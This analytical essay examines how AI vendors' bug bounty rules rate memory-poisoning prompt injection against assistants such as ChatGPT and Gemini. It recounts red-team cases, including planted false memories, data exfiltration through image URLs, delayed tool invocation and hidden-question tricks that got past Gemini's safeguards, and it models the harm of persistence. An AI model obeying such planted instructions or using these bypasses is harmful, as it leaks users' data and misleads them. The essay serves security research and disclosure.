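OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if an attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't mention memory or self-copying, and it mentions scale only for agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website.

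Vendors have good reasons to set a threshold. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that many AI flaws depend on probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. The same injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a vendor can't easily test a repair for something it can't reproduce. A threshold also discourages people from trying an injection a hundred times and reporting the one success.

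A stored injection has more than one success rate. Suppose two attackers each get 1,000 people's assistants to read a hostile document. The first injection lasts for one session and works half the time, so it harms 500 people once each. The second enters long-term memory only 10% of the time, but then acts in 60% of the next twenty sessions. It harms 100 people about twelve times each, or about 1,200 harmful actions in total.

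If OpenAI tests how often a document leads to harm, the first injection meets the threshold and the second falls far below it. The second causes more than twice as many harmful actions but affects a fifth as many people. Which is worse depends on whether repeated harm to the same person adds up. Leaking the same detail twelve times may be little worse than leaking it once, but twelve payments to the attacker would be far worse than one.

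The result also depends on what counts as one attempt. A stored entry with a 6% chance of causing harm per session would fail if an attempt is one session, but pass if an attempt is twelve independent sessions, because the chance of at least one harmful action is then 52%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't define an attempt.

A low success rate also doesn't protect people from a patient attacker. If each document has an independent 10% chance of planting a memory, seven documents have a 52% chance of planting at least one. Spread can also compensate for a low success rate. If each affected employee's email reaches twenty other assistants and one in ten of them follows the injection, each compromised assistant leads to two more on average.

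A better test for stored injections would measure separately how often an entry gets into memory and how often the assistant later acts on it. The vendor could then set a lower minimum rate for the first step if the second was reliable. Pulipaka and colleagues measured both steps this way, so the test is practical, although it takes more work than running one prompt ten times.

A report that misses the 50% threshold may still qualify in two other ways. OpenAI accepts other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the report shows "plausible and material harm", and its 50% requirement appears only in the item on third-party injection. It also considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have discrete, practical fixes. Memory poisoning may suit this second route quite well, because checking memory writes is a more discrete fix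 than making a model immune to injections.

### Red Hat and Bugcrowd

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, rates flaws in the AI models it provides from Low to Critical. It bases the rating on a technical analysis of the flaw and won't change it if someone later releases an exploit. A self-copying attack already in circulation therefore wouldn't raise the rating, although customers would have good reason to act faster.

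Bugcrowd runs bounty programmes for other companies and suggests default priorities for different types of flaw. It rates excessive agency P2, the second-highest of five levels. This would include an assistant that can send email but doesn't need to. The rating is based on the unnecessary permission, so it would be the same whether the attacker used email to leak one document or to copy the injection to the whole company.

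### The three variants under each set of rules

The table below applies these rules to the example attack, using Google's top base rewards for flagship products at launch. Because the leak can hide the effect of persistence, the table also includes a version of the stored variant that adds false statements but leaks nothing. The Windows column is an analogy and rates only the tampering.

| Variant | Microsoft AI bug bar | Windows bug bar (client) | Google AI rewards | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty |
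|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-session | Important, for the leak | Low | Up to $15,000 if the meeting title is sensitive; otherwise probably out of scope | Accepted if the title is sensitive and the leak works at least half the time |
| Stored | Important, for the leak | Important | As above, with context manipulation (up to $5,000) as a fallback | Same conditions, but unclear what counts as an attempt |
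| Stored, no leak | No severity level | Important | Up to $5,000 | Probably rejected unless the false statements cause material harm |
| Self-copying | Important, for the leak | Low, or Important if altering an outgoing email counts as lasting | As for one-session, or up to $20,000 if altering the email counts as a rogue action | Accepted if the leak or the email is harmful enough and works at least half the time |

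Microsoft's AI ratings in the table assume that asking for a summary counts as user interaction. Microsoft's examples of interaction are clicks, so a researcher could argue that an ordinary request to an assistant doesn't count and that the leak should be Critical. For the self-copying variant, this argument is stronger if the next assistant reads incoming email without being asked, but the same is true of a one-session injection that arrives by email.

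Under Microsoft's AI bug bar, persistence makes no difference, with or without the leak. The Windows bug bar puts the one-session and stored variants two levels apart. Google's rules fall in between, since persistence can earn a reward for a report that would otherwise get nothing but adds nothing to a report that already qualifies for a larger one.

Vendors' published rules disagree most about the stored variant without a leak. Depending on which rules an analyst applies, it could be a content problem with no severity, an Important case of tampering, or a qualifying report worth up to $5,000. Microsoft could remove the conflict between its two tables by stating whether an unauthorised change to an assistant's memory counts as tampering.

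Spread counts for less than persistence. Where the self-copying variant rates higher than the one-session variant, it does so because the assistant altered an email without permission. An injection that altered one email and then stopped would rate just as high.

### Out of scope, low severity and low reward

A vendor can rule a flaw out of scope for reasons other than its severity. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its reward programme for open-source software. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes the decision to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid.

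The same flaw can also move in or out of scope when a vendor revises its rules. In 2023, Microsoft said that model poisoning that affected only the attacker was out of scope, but its current AI bug bar rates it as Low. Manipulated output could earn a severity rating in 2023 and now goes through a separate process.

Rewards depend on more than severity. Google increases them for well-written and novel reports, which can turn a $20,000 reward into $30,000 for the same flaw. In 2026, after a surge in AI-driven submissions, it cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser. Some fell to a tenth of their previous amount, according to security researchers cited by SecurityWeek. The cuts didn't mean that browser flaws had become less harmful, and Google still expected its total payments to rise that year.

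Payment doesn't prove that a vendor considers something a security vulnerability. OpenAI created its safety programme partly to accept problems that don't qualify as one. Microsoft's Copilot rules allowed for a report to earn no money but still lead to a fix and public credit for the researcher.

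## Why vendors have rated memory poisoning low

Bounty rules leave vendors plenty of room for judgement. Reports by Johann Rehberger show that OpenAI and Google both gave memory poisoning little weight at first. Google explained its rating publicly, but OpenAI gave Rehberger only a label, so most of the known reasoning is Google's.

### OpenAI and the ChatGPT memory reports

In spring 2024, ChatGPT had a new memory feature that was on by default. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger's account of his tests, describes three ways he tried to write to this memory from untrusted material. A Google document that the user brought into the chat worked, and so did an uploaded image. Web pages were harder because ChatGPT at first refused to save memories while browsing, but he got past this a few times. He could plant dozens of false entries at once or delete all of the user's memories. ChatGPT then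 used the false entries in new conversations.

Rehberger reported the attack to OpenAI in May. OpenAI closed the ticket as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He replied on his blog that the attack had nothing to do with model safety, since it damaged the integrity of stored data and affected all future conversations.

In June he sent a second report. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. This time the attacker planted a memory with instructions to send them everything the user typed and every reply. The app leaked the data by loading an image from the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the web address it requested. Rehberger had reported this channel in April 2023, and OpenAI added a check for unsafe addresses that December, but only to the web version. Because the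 instructions were stored in memory, the theft continued in every new conversation instead of being limited to one.

OpenAI's response changed once Rehberger had demonstrated data theft. In September 2024, it fixed the macOS app to block the leak but not the memory write, and Rehberger warned that an attacker could still use a website or document to save arbitrary memories. His timeline lists no new label for the second report.

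Other researchers kept finding vulnerabilities. The security company Tenable contacted OpenAI in December 2024 about a way to plant memories through ChatGPT's search component, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists no deployed solution. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI patched some of Tenable's wider set of findings, while others still worked on GPT-5. In September 2025, a researcher at the security company Radware reported an attack called ZombieAgent, which OpenAI fixed in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

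### Google's Low/Low rating for Gemini

Rehberger turned to Gemini in autumn 2024, when only paying subscribers had its memory feature. Gemini generally wouldn't use sensitive tools, including memory, while processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how he bypassed this restriction with the delaying technique he had earlier used to fetch a private file.

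The user asked Gemini to summarise a document. Hidden text in the document made Gemini include in its summary an instruction to save certain false facts if the user gave a common reply, such as "yes". Gemini then offered to tell the user more about the subject. When the user accepted, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request and recorded in its long-term memory that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

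Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the delaying technique itself. Google classed it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it. Under the abuse rules in force the following March, reports with those ratings earned public credit but no money.

Fudzilla's *Researcher gives Google Gemini dementia* (2025) reproduces Google's explanation to the news site Ars Technica. Google considered the probability low because the attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the hidden instruction. It considered the impact low because memory had "a limited impact on a user session". It added that the attack was not a "scalable, specific vector of abuse".

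Google later blocked the delaying technique. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by SafeBreach, a security company that had worked on earlier Gemini attacks, reports that in tests of the voice assistant, Gemini refused every attempt to use the technique. But Gemini would still act if it had just asked the user a question that matched the action and the user had agreed. SafeBreach therefore hid the question by putting it in a language the user didn't speak or in link text that Gemini didn't read aloud. The user said "yes" to a harmless question, and Gemini treated this as permission to save a false name.

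SafeBreach reported this in August 2025. In November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a model that looks for malicious instructions, had stopped the attacks. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes other controls, including user confirmation and fixed policies on which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, also writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you solve and move on from.

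### Abuse risks and security vulnerabilities

Google's label affected the rating because Google applies a special test to abuse. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social network may let people upload their contacts to find friends. If lookups are unlimited, a spammer could use the feature to build a huge database of targets. The network would keep the feature but should add a quota. A security vulnerability, by contrast, is a loophole that needs a fix.

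Vendors have a reasonable case for calling memory poisoning abuse. Gemini's memory tool saved a fact after the user said "yes", which is what it was built to do. The attacker didn't steal a password or break into an account. Many of the remedies also resemble quotas more than patches. Rehberger himself recommended asking users to confirm new memories and limiting how many an assistant can save at once. OpenAI may have chosen the "model safety" label for a similar reason, if it thought the fault lay in how the model interpreted text and not in the surrounding software.

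But the spammer in Google's example uses a feature of his own account, while a memory poisoner changes data in someone else's. Rehberger also had to bypass a barrier Google put between untrusted content and the memory tool. Bypassing a control to alter another person's stored data is close to the ordinary meaning of an integrity violation. Spring's developers treated a comparable flaw as a vulnerability in 2026 and rated its integrity impact High.

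The label matters because Google considers an abuse risk significant only if an attacker can scale it up or if it has privacy consequences. One-off abuse is out of scope. Google sets no such condition on that page for security vulnerabilities. A false memory in one person's account leaks nothing and affects nobody else, so it can fail the abuse test even if it badly misleads that person. The distinction has mattered less since October 2025, when Google combined its abuse and security rewards for AI products in a single table, as SecurityWeek reported.

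### What a planted memory could do

In December 2024, Google had good grounds for considering the impact low. Gemini's memories were short facts that personalised its answers, and Rehberger had planted a wrong age and some odd beliefs. Nothing left the user's account. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory*, Google had already restricted how Gemini displayed links after Rehberger used them to leak data. The ChatGPT spyware attack therefore had no known equivalent in Gemini.

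OpenAI's first decision is harder to defend on these grounds. When Rehberger reported the false memories in May 2024, the company had known about the image leak for a year, and its apps were still vulnerable. His first memory report demonstrated only false entries, and FIRST tells CVSS analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can reach. But OpenAI could have predicted the June attack by combining that report with what it already knew about the image leak.

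Google's phrase "a user session" also understates what memory does. Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that ChatGPT considers its saved memories before each response, so one entry can influence every later conversation. Rehberger warned that an assistant with corrupted memory might withhold information, refuse to discuss some topics or spread falsehoods. He didn't demonstrate those harms on Gemini, though, and a wrong age in its memory is weak evidence for them.

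Summaries of a larger study of Gemini are often more alarming than its findings on memory. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. In a typical attack, the victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, and Gemini read a hostile instruction in the title of an invitation. When the victim then thanked Gemini, it carried out the instruction.

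The method for rating each scenario is adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. A scenario's impact is the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy), each rated from negligible to critical. For example, showing someone disinformation is a minor safety harm, while stealing their emails is a critical privacy harm. A matrix combines the impact with a likelihood level to give the risk.

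| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening the windows at home, stealing emails, a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Toxic content, switching on the boiler, controlling the lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation through long-term memory |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of their scenarios were rated high or above, but their list shows 10 out of 14, or 71%. The difference may come from the video scenario, which takes up two rows in their full table because they tested it on two products. Counting both rows gives 11 out of 15, or 73%. They also did not demonstrate two of the fourteen scenarios anew. The memory case relies on Rehberger's earlier attack, and the worm is a projection from their theft of email data.

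The study therefore supports Google's memory rating more than its headline figure suggests. The ten serious scenarios don't depend on long-term memory, and the only memory scenario has the lowest rating. That rating is probably one level too low, though. Nassi and colleagues call the scenario's impact minor in the text, and in their matrix a minor impact and a "very likely" attack give a Medium risk. But their table records the impact as negligible, which gives Low.

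SafeBreach later disclosed that its researchers had tried and failed to reach Gemini's long-term memory with the delaying technique during that study. Google seemed to protect memory more strictly than the controls for a victim's windows.

Google also responded more forcefully to this study than to Rehberger's report. Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025, ten days after Fudzilla covered the memory attack. Google asked for 90 days and began what it called a "focused, high-priority effort". It required confirmation for more sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links and improved injection detection. Google described the attacks as theoretical, although the researchers had filmed demonstrations on their own accounts. Like OpenAI, Google responded faster to a demonstration of serious harm than to a false memory.

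Researchers have since connected memory to more serious actions. In tests reported in August 2025, SafeBreach planted a false name and also made Gemini schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, so SafeBreach warned that an attack through a phone could also affect a computer, tablet or smart speaker.

ChatGPT changed in a similar way. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how users can connect ChatGPT to Gmail, GitHub, Teams and other services in a few clicks. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that Radware used an indirect prompt injection to steal data and put lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. When an assistant has access to a mailbox, a planted memory can do far more than make it get the user's age wrong.

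### How much depends on tricking the user

Rehberger agreed with Google that his attack involved some social engineering. The victim had to give Gemini a hostile document, then reply in the same conversation with one of the expected words. If one recipient in ten asked Gemini to summarize the document and half of those gave a suitable reply, the attack would succeed against 5% of recipients, so a low rating for any one target would be fair.

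But neither step requires much carelessness. Summarising other people's documents is one of the main uses of an assistant, and the reply was an ordinary answer to a question from Gemini. According to Fudzilla's article, users would naturally meet these conditions.

Attacks through calendar invitations require even less from the victim. Nassi and colleagues call their method a "1/2-click" attack because the victim must do something, but it is something many people do several times a day. The attacker needs the victim's email address. Some calendar settings block invitations from unknown senders, but Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the permissive default.

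However, their likelihood score is an average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, and doesn't measure how often victims fall for an attack.

| Factor | Scores 3 | Scores 0 | Typical Gemini attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Equipment restricted to threat actors | 3 |
| Expertise | Layperson | Team of data scientists | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 |
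| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | How the assistant is implemented | 2 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive | 2 |

The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". Rehberger's memory attack might score 1 for user interaction, because Nassi and colleagues treat asking about recent Google documents as a less common action. The average would then be 2.33, or "likely", but Google called the likelihood low.

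Averaging partly explains this gap. An attack that scored 0 on user interaction and 3 on every other factor would still average 2.5. But an attack fails if the victim won't take a necessary step, even if it requires only a cheap laptop. The score is better evidence that an attack is easy to launch than that it will work, which is what Google's reason was about.

The estimate of how well defences would work has a similar weakness. Nassi and colleagues assumed that attackers would need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation to get past a full set of safeguards. This assumption lowers the average to 1.17 and the likelihood to "unlikely". SafeBreach then used trial and error to beat the safeguards Google had deployed, with a question in Chinese and text that Gemini didn't read aloud. Google's safeguards weren't identical to the proposed set, but the episode suggests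 the effort needed to bypass defences is hard to predict.

Voice assistants also make it easier to get the reply an attacker needs. Gemini opens the microphone after asking a question, and someone who is driving will probably answer without looking at the screen. Many memory attacks still require the user to do something, but that is now a weaker reason for a low rating because the action may be a single "yes" to a harmless-sounding question.

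### Notices and deletion

Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory, with a link to the page where the user could delete it. ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated", and users could inspect the change, remove entries or turn memory off. A victim who reads the notice promptly can delete the entry before it does any harm. The quoted explanation doesn't mention this safeguard, but Google's abuse rules took into account how likely the victim was to discover an attack.

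Rehberger acknowledged that the notice helped, but thought many users might ignore it. They may have good reason to, because assistants also save memories during normal use, and "Memory updated" looks the same whether the entry came from the user or an attacker. None of these researchers measured how many people read the notices, so we don't know how much the notices protect users.

Deleting a poisoned memory also doesn't retrieve data that the assistant has already leaked or correct a decision the user has already made. In ChatGPT's case, the attacker could also delete the victim's genuine memories, and the victim couldn't tell from the list of remaining entries what was missing.

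Rehberger recommended asking the user for confirmation before each save, which would be a stronger safeguard than a notice afterwards. But SafeBreach's attack worked by getting the user to say yes to a question they hadn't understood. A spoken "yes" is therefore weak evidence of consent unless the user has heard or read exactly what the assistant is about to store.

### Whether the attack scales

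In December 2024, Google could point to several limits on the attack's scale. Each victim had to open the document in a separate conversation and give the right kind of reply, and only subscribers had the memory feature. Rehberger had demonstrated the attack only on his own account.

But an attacker can send one document to thousands of people. At the 5% success rate in the earlier example, a thousand recipients would produce 50 poisoned memories. Attackers can also plant an injection where people will find it. The same month Rehberger reported the Gemini attack, Tenable told OpenAI about a method for attacking ChatGPT that could work from comments on popular websites. Any reader who asked ChatGPT to summarise the page could be affected.

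Microsoft published evidence in February 2026 that people were trying to poison AI assistants' memories in practice. Its security researchers call the technique AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or sends a link by email. Either one opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the user expects, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

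Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. They created the buttons with the help of free tools, including a software package promoted as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

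These attempts suggest that attackers can use memory poisoning repeatedly. A single button can serve every visitor to a site, and visitors click it to get a summary, so the attacker doesn't need a separate phishing message. Microsoft also found ordinary marketers using the technique, which suggests that it requires neither unusual skill nor a criminal motive.

The study can't show how often the technique succeeds, because Microsoft counted prompts, not clicks, saved memories or changed recommendations. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* reports that OpenAI had added protections in April 2025 against links that submit a prompt automatically. Some of the ChatGPT links may therefore have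 done nothing until the user pressed another button.

Microsoft also didn't publish the total number of links it reviewed, so a rate can't be calculated from the 50 prompts. It searched email, which would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites. Microsoft's examples of serious consequences, such as a business owner who invests company reserves on biased advice, are hypothetical.

The evidence is also less direct for Gemini, because Microsoft's examples of pre-filled links open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok instead. The text in those links enters the conversation as the user's own prompt, whereas Rehberger's instructions arrived in a document. A rule that blocks memory writes while an assistant reads untrusted documents might not catch a poisoned link, and a warning about links wouldn't stop a poisoned document. Microsoft's study shows that people attempt memory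 poisoning at scale, but it doesn't show that Rehberger's version would have spread widely.

Microsoft's study partly supports Google's decision to classify memory poisoning as abuse, since businesses were misusing a helpful feature for promotion, much like the spammer who uploads contacts. But under Google's test, abuse is significant when an attacker can scale it up. If memory poisoning does belong in the abuse category, Microsoft's findings are a reason to rate it higher within that category.

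### Which premises have weakened

Google's strongest argument for a low rating in December 2024 was that the impact was limited. Rehberger had shown that he could plant false facts in Gemini's memory, but he had not demonstrated theft or unauthorised actions, and Google had closed the most obvious route for a leak. That argument was already wrong for ChatGPT's macOS app in May 2024, because a planted memory could exploit a leak OpenAI knew about. It became much weaker for both products in 2025, as researchers combined memory attacks with scheduled tasks and access to email. Vendors rating a memory write today should check what the assistant can do when it reads the entry, including with tools they added after the original report.

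The scale premise was doubtful from the start. An attacker can send a document to more people with almost no extra effort, so the difficulty of attacking each victim limits the success rate more than it limits the number of attempts. Microsoft's 2026 findings made this easier to see, but Google could have concluded the same from its own example of contact lookups.

The argument that an attack needs the user's help has weakened more gradually. It was a fair reason to lower the rating of Rehberger's two-step attack, but probably not enough to call the attack unlikely. Voice conversations have since made the second step easier, and TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that one of Radware's attacks needed no click. Notices still help people who read them, but they offer less protection to someone listening to an assistant while driving.

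Under Google's old rules, an attack's probability could outweigh almost any change in its impact. If the probability of the Gemini attack had stayed Low, raising its impact from Low to High would have earned Rehberger only a tenth of the maximum reward. The rating therefore depended largely on how often users would summarise such a document and reply "yes", and neither Google nor Rehberger published measurements of this.

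## Should persistence raise severity in its own right?

OpenAI and Google rated memory poisoning mostly by the effects a researcher had demonstrated with a planted entry. This leaves open whether an injection that stays in memory should get a higher severity rating than one that does equal harm each time it acts but doesn't stay.

### What persistence adds

Duration, delay and difficulty of removal are separate properties, and an injection can have one without the others. Duration is how long the injected entry can keep acting, and a longer duration gives the attacker more chances to do harm. Delay is the time between the entry's arrival and its first effect. Difficulty of removal is how much work it takes to remove the entry once someone knows about it.

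*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted rule to send the attacker a blind copy of the month-end financial report. The rule might lie idle for four weeks and then act only once. An entry that adds a false statement to every answer acts immediately and often, yet the user may be able to delete it with one click. If an assistant has already copied an instruction into several notes, it is hard to remove even when someone notices within the hour.

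Delay matters because the user's setup can change. An instruction planted in January can reach a mailbox that the user connects in March. The model can change too. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted a rule in an agent's instruction file requiring new code to expose the user's private login key. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed it, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did in eight of ten trials. A user who is running out of usage allowance may switch to a weaker model, which then reads the same file.

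Delay also makes an attack harder to trace. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to use a certain company in future expense summaries, and the agent saves it as a default rule. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary and gets one with the wrong company as the recipient. The task looks complete, and the note that caused the error is no longer in the conversation.

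Finally, a software patch that blocks unsafe memory writes may not remove the entries attackers have already planted, which then remain until the vendor or the user deletes them.

### The argument for escalation

The case for a higher rating needs four premises:

1. If one vulnerability lets an attacker do more harm than another and is no harder to exploit, it is more severe.
2. A stored injection can act in many sessions after a single attack.
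3. The harm from those sessions adds up.
4. Ordinary impact ratings leave some of that total out.

The premise about severity is open to dispute because the extra harm from persistence depends on both the product's design and how people use it. The design determines whether the assistant loads its memory automatically and whether entries expire. These are fixed properties of the kind that severity is supposed to measure. How many sessions a person holds and what they connect to the assistant depend on the setting, so a critic would be right to count that part of the harm as risk.

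The stored variant of the example attack scores 5.4 under CVSS 3.1 whether it acts once or for months, which supports the claim about impact ratings. Experiments can show whether stored injections keep acting. The premise that harm adds up is the weakest, because whether it does depends on the kind of harm.

### A simple model of repeated harm

Suppose an entry does harm *h* with probability *q* in every session where it is present, including the one in which it arrives. Suppose it survives from each session to the next with probability *s*. It is then present in the second session with probability s, in the third with probability s², and so on. The expected harm is

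qh + sqh + s²qh + … = qh ÷ (1 − s)

A one-session injection has an expected harm of qh, so persistence multiplies the expected harm by 1 ÷ (1 − s). The multiplier is 2 if s is 0.5, 10 if s is 0.9 and 20 if s is 0.95. When s is close to 1, a small error in s therefore changes the multiplier a lot.

The sum also counts infinitely many sessions, more than any user will have. Over *n* sessions, the multiplier is (1 − sⁿ) ÷ (1 − s). With s at 0.9, that is 4.1 after five sessions and 8.8 after twenty.

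Another assumption is that the injection is as likely to act later as it was at first. In practice, the assistant reads the hostile document directly in the first session, but later has to retrieve the entry. If the chance of harm is q₁ in the first session and q₂ in each later session where the entry survives, the multiplier becomes

1 + (q₂ ÷ q₁) × s ÷ (1 − s)

If an injection works 60% of the time at first, and the assistant retrieves the entry in one in ten later sessions and then acts on it 60% of the time, the multiplier drops from 10 to 1.9 when s is 0.9.

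The model fails altogether when harm doesn't accumulate. If the first session sends the attacker everything worth taking, later sessions have nothing to add. For a harm that can happen only once, what counts is the chance that it ever happens. Either it happens in the current session, or the entry survives and gets another try, which gives a total chance of

q ÷ (1 − s × (1 − q))

| Chance of success per session | One-session injection | Stored injection, s = 0.9 | Multiplier |
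|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 1.6 |
| 6% | 6% | 39% | 6.5 |

Persistence thus helps an unreliable attack by giving it more tries, and does nothing for one that always works.

Gadgil and colleagues observed a harm of this type. One of their planted rules made coding agents install an outdated package with known vulnerabilities. Haiku 4.5 installed it in 80% of first tests but only 10% of second tests, because the package was already there from the first.

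The multiplier can also understate the danger, because it scales the harm the attack could do in the first session. Suppose the assistant has nothing worth stealing until the user connects a mailbox just before the sixth session. An injection that lasts only for the first session does no harm, and multiplying that harm still gives zero. With s at 0.9, a stored injection has an expected harm of 0.9⁵ × qh ÷ 0.1, or about 5.9qh, because it may survive until the mailbox is connected.

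### What the 2026 experiments measured

Several research groups have measured parts of this process, though none followed ordinary users over months.

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 486 test cases around an agent with memory, a file workspace and tools for shopping, travel or finance. They gave the agent the attacker's request in one session, erased the conversation, kept the stored state and opened a new session with an innocent request. Across five models, the agent stored the hostile content in 77% of attempts and loaded 86% of what it had stored. It acted on 65% of what it loaded, for an overall success rate of 42%.

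The agent always loaded content stored in files it read automatically, but only about half of the content it had to search for. Most of the failures occurred because the agent never ran a search.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found a similar gap between two agent products, OpenClaw and HERMES, running the same model. HERMES adds its saved memory to the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's agent has to decide to check its memory. Attacks planted an entry in 34% of attempts on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Planted entries influenced a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The difference comes from the products' design, which supports counting some of it towards severity. But the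 study used only one model, and many test cases gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block instead of having it fetch an email or a web page.

The planted memory's relevance to a later request matters as much as design. Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with related and unrelated requests. The memory system retrieved the false entry for 90–98% of related requests but only 3–18% of unrelated ones. Their range of 60–89% for retrieved memories covers only related requests, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) rightly cautions that such a rate isn't end-to-end. Measured from document to later action, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of related cases, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

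Most of that variation comes from the writing step. When models managed their own memory, the attack planted instructions about agents' actions in 97% of attempts on GPT-5.4 and 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. This confirms the attack works outside the laboratory, but the researchers had picked only attacks that had already succeeded.

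*MemoryDojo* comes closest to measuring the multiplier. It put one hostile passage into the first of a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, and ran GPT-5.6-Luna through the series with five memory systems. When all the tasks came from the same field, basic attacks succeeded in 21–25% of first sessions and 8–21% of later ones. With an average of 8.6 sessions per series, persistence multiplied the expected number of harmful sessions by 3.6 to 7.7, depending on the memory system.

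The harm behind those averages was unevenly distributed. With one system, Letta, five out of every six series had no later harm, and the rest had about seven harmful sessions each. The stored attack would have been no worse than a one-session attack for most users, but much worse for a few.

In mixed series of up to 60 tasks, the later success rate fell with distance from the attack in four of the systems, as the model predicts when s is below 1. With Letta, it stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta always keeps part of its memory in the language model's context. For Letta, s is close to 1, so only the number of sessions limits the harm.

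Yet the later success rate of attacks on Letta dropped to zero when the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations. The highest rate in that test was 5.3%, for a system called Memora. The multiplier can therefore differ widely between a new account and an old one on the same product.

| Study | What it tested | Hostile content stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Five models in one agent | 77% | 42% of all attempts |
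| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | One model in OpenClaw and HERMES | 34% and 67% | 17% and 65% of stored entries |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models, instructions about agents' actions | 6.5–97% when the model manages its memory | 3–66% of related requests, end to end, with an outside program selecting memories |
| *MemoryDojo* | One model with five memory systems, basic attacks | 61–99% | 8–21% of later same-field tasks |
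| Gao and colleagues | Ten models, no defences | Included in the later figure | 63% of tasks chosen to trigger the entry |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Four models in two coding agents | Planted by the researchers | 0–100%, depending on model and goal |

The rates in the columns have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the studies. The studies consistently show that stored injections often act in later sessions. The value of *s* is much less certain, because the laboratory tests have no user who might notice something odd and delete it.

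### Whether impact ratings already cover it

A critic of escalation could reply that an analyst can already set the integrity impact to High. Raising the score again for persistence would then count the same harm twice, as OWASP's AIVSS does in its memory case.

This is a good objection to an automatic supplement, but it doesn't show that analysts count the harm even once. An analyst who rates each small leak separately will set every metric to Low and leave out the combined harm.

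One way to count persistence only once is to rate all the harm a stored entry could plausibly do as if it happened in a single session. *MemoryDojo* gives the example of an email containing a false preference for forwarding invoices to an outside address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference may leak every invoice from then on. An analyst who would rate the theft of a company's invoices in one session as High confidentiality impact should give the stored attack the same rating. If leaking twenty meeting titles at once would still be Low impact, persistence doesn't raise the severity of leaking them over several sessions.

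The test needs a time limit, since almost any effect becomes serious if it goes on forever. A vendor could set the limit at a fixed number of sessions, or at the usual lifetime of an entry in its product, and publish it.

### Whether storage is only a feature

*MemHarmBench* usefully distinguishes between saving a rule and accepting it from the wrong source. The company in the expense summary came from a note, not from the user, and the agent treated the note as having authority to set rules when it had none. Accepting the rule was a flaw even though the saving worked as intended, so a vendor can't dismiss the problem by arguing that the saved entry only shows the memory feature working as built.

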